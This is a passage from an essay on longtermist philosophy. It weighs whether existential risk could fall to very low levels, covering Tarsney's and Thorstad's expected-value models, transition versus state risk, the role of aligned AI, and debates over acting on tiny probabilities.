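- It also prevents the later creation of dangerous AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No one with harmful aims ever controls it.
- No unknown danger destroys humanity first.

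These premises support one another to some extent. For example, an AI that could prevent engineered pandemics would probably also be better at stopping hostile AI. It wouldn't have to eliminate natural disasters, since Ord estimates that the risk from them is already about 0.01% per century.

The requirement that AI stay aligned is harder to meet. If the system that protected humanity had a 1% chance per century of failing disastrously, post-peril risk would be at least 1% per century, too high to expect a very long future. It also matters who controls the AI, since a dictator with obedient AI might prevent extinction while holding power forever. That would be an existential catastrophe too, but it would count as safety in Tarsney's and Thorstad's models.

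AI could reduce risk much faster than economic growth could, if safety research is productive enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the model, safety knowledge builds up and keeps protecting later systems. In the main scenario, a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety research can halve the danger at a given level of AI capability every 2.9 months. At that pace, a 2,000-fold reduction would take less than three years.

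That rate is an assumption based on other people's judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. He also models only the loss of human control over AI, not risks such as pandemics or war. In the same scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Doing safety research first could reduce this to 8% with a delay of about a year, even if the research is much less productive than he assumes. But the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that a laboratory in a race may not accept the delay.

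### Risks that come only once

Existential risk per century may be a misleading measure if much of the danger comes from a single event. Researchers call the danger of making a change, such as building a much more powerful kind of AI, a transition risk. A state risk lasts as long as the dangerous situation does. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was a transition risk, and it passed with the test. The danger of nuclear war is a state risk and has remained.

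Suppose that building the first superhuman AI carries a 20% risk of extinction and that no other risk exists. Humanity then has an 80% chance of lasting indefinitely, whether it builds the AI in ten years or in a thousand. If the chance of building it were 10% in each century, the extinction risk would be 2% per century until the AI was built, possibly for a very long time. But cutting the risk of the transition to superhuman AI from 20% to 18% would still raise humanity's chance of lasting indefinitely by two percentage points. A long perilous period is therefore much less of a problem for the time of perils hypothesis if the risk comes from a single transition.

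Tarsney points out that new technologies keep bringing new dangers. This is a serious difficulty for this view, because the next transition may not be the last. With a 20% risk at each transition, humanity would have a 33% chance of surviving five and about a 1% chance of surviving twenty.

Such a series could end if humanity ran out of dangerous technologies to discover, but nobody knows how many remain. It could also end if one transition gave humanity the means to handle all the later ones. Aligned AI might provide those means, which would make the AI transition different from the earlier ones. But AI could also speed up the discovery of other dangerous technologies, and Bernard warns that the discoveries might come faster than people can manage the risks.

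The AI transition may also leave a lasting state risk, as nuclear weapons did. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of AI development, assumes that half of the cumulative danger comes from advances in capability and half from keeping powerful systems in operation. Pausing development stops the danger from advances, but the danger from operation continues and shrinks only as safety knowledge grows. Even if people survive the arrival of powerful AI, the risk afterward therefore depends on whether they can keep it safe indefinitely.

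Only the arguments from wealth and advanced AI describe a process that could bring existential risk down to about 0.01% per century. Greater wealth could do it if money can always buy more safety and governments eventually spend enough, but it might take more than a thousand years. AI could do it much sooner, but it would have to remain aligned and under responsible control for as long as risk is supposed to stay low. Greater unity would make both more likely by reducing the pressure to race, and space settlement could help keep risk low later.

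## Is a small probability of such a fall enough?

Someone can doubt that existential risk will ever fall to 0.01% per century and still give the possibility some weight. If such a fall would make preventing extinction a billion times more valuable, even a one-in-a-million chance of it makes prevention about a thousand times more valuable in expectation. People dispute whether the chance is at least one in a million, and whether anyone should act on such small probabilities.

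### When the rate is constant but unknown

Tarsney points out that the expected rate of nullifying events, r, falls over time when we are uncertain about r, even if the true rate is constant, because long survival is evidence against the higher rates.

For example, suppose r is either 10^−2 or 10^−6 per year, with even odds. The expected rate starts at about 5×10^−3. If no event occurs, it falls to 2.7×10^−3 after 100 years, 6.8×10^−5 after 500 years, and about 1.5×10^−6 after 1,000 years. At the higher rate, the chance of 1,000 years without an event is only one in 22,000, so by then the lower rate is almost certainly the true one.

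The longtermist grant's expected value is the average of its values at the two possible rates, which is very different from its value at the average rate. In the cubic growth model, the grant is worth about 47 million times as much as public health if r is 10^−6, and almost nothing if r is 10^−2. If the two rates are equally likely, the grant's expected value is about 24 million times that of public health. If r were known to be 5×10^−3, roughly the average of the two rates, the grant would be worth about three millionths as much as public health.

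This doesn't remove the need for a real fall in risk. Tarsney keeps p, the grant's effect on the chance of surviving the next thousand years, the same at every value of r. But if the same unknown level of risk applies now and later, a low level also leaves little risk today for the grant to remove.

Thorstad's constant-risk model shows how much this matters. Suppose extinction risk is either 20% per century forever or 0.001% per century forever, with even odds. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century at either level of risk, and so a tenth of a century overall. Using averages gives 500 centuries instead. The average risk this century is 10%, so the cut would save the world with a probability of 1%, and the saved world would last about 50,000 centuries on average. This overestimates the cut's value because there is a lot of risk to remove only if the future is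 short.

### Tarsney's minimum credences

Tarsney avoids guessing a full probability distribution for each input. Instead, he asks how little credence (degree of belief) a reasonable person could give to assumptions that favour longtermism. He thinks anyone should give the cubic growth model at least one chance in a thousand, supposing that humanity survives the next thousand years. If that model is right, he suggests these minimums:

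- one in a thousand that r is 10^−6 per year or lower
- one in a hundred that settlement advances at 80% of the speed of light or faster
- one in a million that people use the energy of whole stars to run simulated minds, with the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives per star instead of 300 million.

He assigns the remaining probability to the steady state model with a rate of 10^−3 per year and his other cautious inputs. The table shows the grant's lowest possible value under these assumptions, as a multiple of the value of public health.

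| Favourable assumptions | Joint credence | Minimum value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic growth only | 10^−3 | 1.23×10^−5 |
| Cubic growth and fast settlement | 10^−5 | 1.38×10^−5 |
| Cubic growth and low r | 10^−6 | 47.4 |
| Cubic growth and simulated minds | 10^−9 | 1,110 |
| Cubic growth, low r and simulated minds | 10^−12 | 1.58×10^11 |
| All four | 10^−14 | 1.6×10^11 |

A one-in-a-million credence in cubic growth with a low r is therefore enough to make the grant at least 47 times as valuable as public health. Tarsney admits that his minimums are partly subjective. A reviewer of his paper suggested that the probability of simulated minds on that scale, or of such fast settlement, might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, because both seem technically feasible and people would have understandable motives for pursuing them.

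Tarsney is less comfortable with what the result implies people should do, because the choice may be fanatical, meaning that tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide it. At his low estimate of p, the grant has a 2×10^−14 chance of making any difference to whether civilization survives the millennium. Its advantage over public health may also depend on further unlikely assumptions, which bring the joint probability to 10^−18 or less. Someone who puts p at 10^−7 and finds those assumptions more likely than not might put the joint probability at 10^−8 or more, so how fanatical the choice is depends heavily on the inputs. Tarsney has also developed a theory of when people may ignore small probabilities. He thinks it probably still requires them to choose the longtermist grant if that has the higher expected value, but he calls such cases borderline.

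### Thorstad's concession in 2022

Thorstad accepted part of this argument in the comments on his 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post. He agreed that, under many assumptions, reducing existential risk has astronomical value if there is a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils, meaning a short perilous period followed by very low risk.

Those assumptions have to include more than a fall in risk, as a new calculation with his formula shows. Suppose risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% after that. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 160v, where v is the value of one century. A one-in-a-million chance of this fall in risk adds only 0.00016v, far less than the 0.1v that the cut is worth if risk never falls. Even if risk fell to zero and humanity then spent 500 million years on Earth, the same chance would add only 0.08v. A credence that small matters only if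 the value of each century also grows enormously, for example because people settle other stars. A 1% credence adds 1.6v if risk falls to 0.01%, and about 800v if it falls to zero for those 500 million years.

Thorstad added that risk might not stay low after it falls, because it could flare up whenever someone invents another dangerous technology. If post-peril risk were 0.01% per century but returned to 20% for one century in every hundred, civilization would last fewer than 500 centuries on average, instead of 10,000. He also thought that, without a supporting argument, the time of perils hypothesis might deserve a probability below one in a million or even one in a billion, because few quantities rise quickly, drop to almost nothing and then stay there forever.

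### How surprising would a fall be?

A commenter replied that the alternatives are surprising too. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. At an extinction risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in ten trillion, and even at 0.1% it would be only 5%. Risk was therefore almost certainly low for most of human history. Anyone who thinks it is 20% now already believes that it has risen enormously, and it will either stay high or come back down. The commenter didn't see why a lasting rise should be much more likely than a temporary one, and so wouldn't put the time of perils hypothesis below 10% without strong evidence against it.

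This argument makes some fall in risk less surprising, but it gives much less support to the strong version of the hypothesis, because risk could instead fall slowly, fall only a little, or fluctuate. If large changes are rare, the recent rise in risk may also last. After others raised these points, the commenter accepted that such reasoning might justify a probability between 10% and 0.1%, but not one in 100,000. The historical record also comes from a time when nobody could engineer a pandemic, so it is weak evidence about how well people will control such technologies.

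A commenter on a later essay argued that believing in such a fall also requires overconfidence, because anyone who gives the time of perils hypothesis a 10% chance must think there is a fair chance that extinction risk will be almost zero in some distant century. The commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that risk could decline gradually, roughly in proportion to 1/N in the Nth century. Surviving for N centuries is evidence of low risk, so no step in that decline looks overconfident, and the expected length of the future has no upper limit.

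But a decline that slow adds little unless the value of each century grows. If risk starts at 20% and is 1/(N+4) in the Nth century, humanity's expected survival over the next 500 million years is about 56 centuries, compared with four if risk stays at 20%. If the value of a century grows with the cube of N, the same decline raises the expected value of the future from about 2,400v to more than 10^20 v.

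### Does a 1% credence settle the matter?

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that critics of longtermism often wrongly conclude that the expected stakes are low because the stakes are low in the model they find most credible. Even if that model deserves 99% credence, the models that share the other 1% can supply nearly all the expected value. A critic therefore has to show that high-stakes scenarios are vanishingly unlikely, or that equally credible scenarios with the opposite effect cancel them out.

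Chappell uses Thorstad's paper as an example. He quotes its claims that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false" and that the arguments for it are "inconclusive", and replies that neither is enough to defeat the case for reducing existential risk.

Both phrases come from the March 2022 working paper, where Thorstad uses the stronger one in the abstract and the weaker one in the conclusion. The penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* keeps "inconclusive" but softens the abstract's verdict on the hypothesis to "questionable". Neither version estimates the probability of the hypothesis or argues that it is negligible. Yet both present the argument as compatible with standard expected utility theory, under which a hypothesis that is probably false can still determine which action is best.

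Chappell's criticism of the paper is therefore fair. Thorstad allows "some probability" that settlers on Mars would survive a catastrophe on Earth. He dismisses this as too little to support a large fall in risk, but doesn't ask how much it would add to expected value. His 2022 forum comments show that he understood the point about small probabilities. He later explained that academic readers already know uncertainty matters, and that he had not given enough evidence to assign the hypothesis a number.

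The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to Thorstad's paper on mistakes in estimates of the value of reducing risk. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a state of almost no extinction risk is possible, and a 10% chance that a civilization saved from one disaster will survive long enough to reach it. Together, these chances make preventing the disaster 100 times less valuable. But if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10^52 happy people, the expected number is 10^48. Lowering extinction risk by one part in 10^20 would still add 10^26 lives in expectation after the hundredfold reduction.

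Bentham's Bulldog also expects the reply that larger futures are proportionally less likely. He answers that anyone who is unsure of this must give some weight to models in which the probability falls more slowly, and those models will account for most of the expected value. One reader objected that, in ordinary life, expected payoffs often do shrink as the promised reward grows. Another pointed out that the case for reducing risk today depends on a future technology that can remove nearly all danger, and that many people doubt there will be one.

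The 10% figures are only illustrations, and the argument proves too much. Bentham's Bulldog also considers a one-in-a-trillion chance of unimaginably more people, and even a chance of infinitely many. If such chances settle the question, whether risk is likely to fall hardly matters. Equally small chances that an intervention will make an enormous future worse would count just as much, and nobody can estimate those either.

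### The default probability

Thorstad replied to both writers in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. The "gambit" is to give a doubtful claim a small but useful probability without offering much new evidence for it. He objects that anyone can invent scenarios with high stakes. In his "time of carols" hypothesis, for example, everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. This would be terrible if true, but he would happily give it a probability below 10^−100.

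Thorstad argues that the time of perils hypothesis should also start with a low probability, because the versions behind very high estimates of value combine several strong claims. Existential risk must be about 10–20% this century, fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. People who make those estimates usually also assume that population and welfare will grow fast and that the future is unlikely to be bad. Thorstad doubts that the probability of the combination should be near 1%, and says it is not obvious that it should be even 10^−5 or 10^−15.

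Chappell answered in a comment that he had already made an exception for scenarios that cancel each other out, and that the time of carols is not remotely as credible as the time of perils. He had used 1% as an illustration and was not trying to persuade anyone who considers the true figure negligible. He added that Thorstad was now defending a claim he had never made in his published paper. In later comments, he objected that Thorstad was treating his own starting probabilities as the default and leaving everyone else to argue against them.

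Thorstad is right that most detailed predictions about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, since only one of them can come true. But the time of perils hypothesis covers every way risk could fall far and stay low. Another commenter noted that people also have a lasting reason to aim for such a future, since they generally don't want humanity to die out, while hardly anyone would aim for the time of carols.

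The strong claims also make one another more likely. Whatever could cut risk 10,000-fold would probably help keep it low, so multiplying the claims' separate probabilities would understate the probability that all of them are true. Someone who accepts existential risk pessimism already grants that risk is high now. To give the other three claims a joint probability of 10^−15, they would have to give each one, on average, a chance of only one in 100,000 even if the ones before it were true. The reasons for expecting a fall are too uncertain to establish a probability of 1%, but someone so confident that none of them will work would also need an argument.

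### How small is too small?

The new figures below, calculated from Tarsney's results, give the credence in r = 10^−6 at which the longtermist grant matches public health, if the grant is worth nothing otherwise. In the cubic growth column, the credence is in cubic growth and the low rate together. The two higher values of p come from published estimates that Tarsney cites for comparison.

| Effect of the grant on survival, p | Cubic growth model | Steady state model |
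|---|---|---|
| 2×10^−14 (Tarsney's low estimate) | 2×10^−8 | Certainty is not enough |
| 8×10^−10 (highest biosecurity estimate) | 5×10^−13 | 0.2% |
| 10^−7 (Todd's estimate) | 4×10^−15 | 0.002% |

At Tarsney's p, a credence of about one in 50 million in such a fall is enough to make the grant worth as much as public health in the cubic growth model. In the steady state model, the grant would be worth only 1.2% as much as public health even if r were certain to be 10^−6. At Todd's p, no fall is needed, because the grant is worth 60 times as much as public health in the steady state model even if r stays at 10^−3 per year.

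Thorstad warns that longtermists can't keep appealing to small probabilities, because each appeal lowers the expected value of their interventions by orders of magnitude. In his strategy of "shedding zeroes", a series of objections may together defeat longtermism even if none could alone. At Tarsney's p, a few objections can be enough. If cubic growth and r = 10^−6 are both certain, the grant has 47 million times the value of public health. Settlement at 0.5% of the speed of light reduces this to about 41,000 times. A 1% credence in the low rate reduces it to 410, and a 1% credence that people will settle the stars at all reduces it to 4. If doubts about whether the future will be good remove another nine-tenths of the value, the grant is worth less than public health.

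With Todd's value of p, the same doubts would leave the grant about two million times as valuable as public health. The doubts may also overlap, since a civilization stable enough to last a million years is probably more likely to settle other stars. If so, multiplying them as if they were independent would count some of the doubt twice.

Some arguments for longtermism need the longtermist option to be more than slightly better than the alternatives. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that very high stakes can outweigh most of our other moral reasons, such as the freedom to favour our own projects. As Thorstad points out, this argument requires the longtermist option to be much better than the alternatives, so a smaller drop in its expected value would defeat it.

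People who reject fanaticism may also ignore the smallest probabilities. Thorstad cites a threshold of 5×10^−16 from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Tarsney's p is 40 times higher, but multiplying it by a 1% credence in the time of perils gives 2×10^−16, which is below the threshold. By that standard, a 1% credence would not justify a $1 million grant.

The answer changes if the threshold applies to what society does as a whole. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. Multiplying that chance by even a one-in-a-million credence in the time of perils gives 10^−11, about 20,000 times Monton's threshold.
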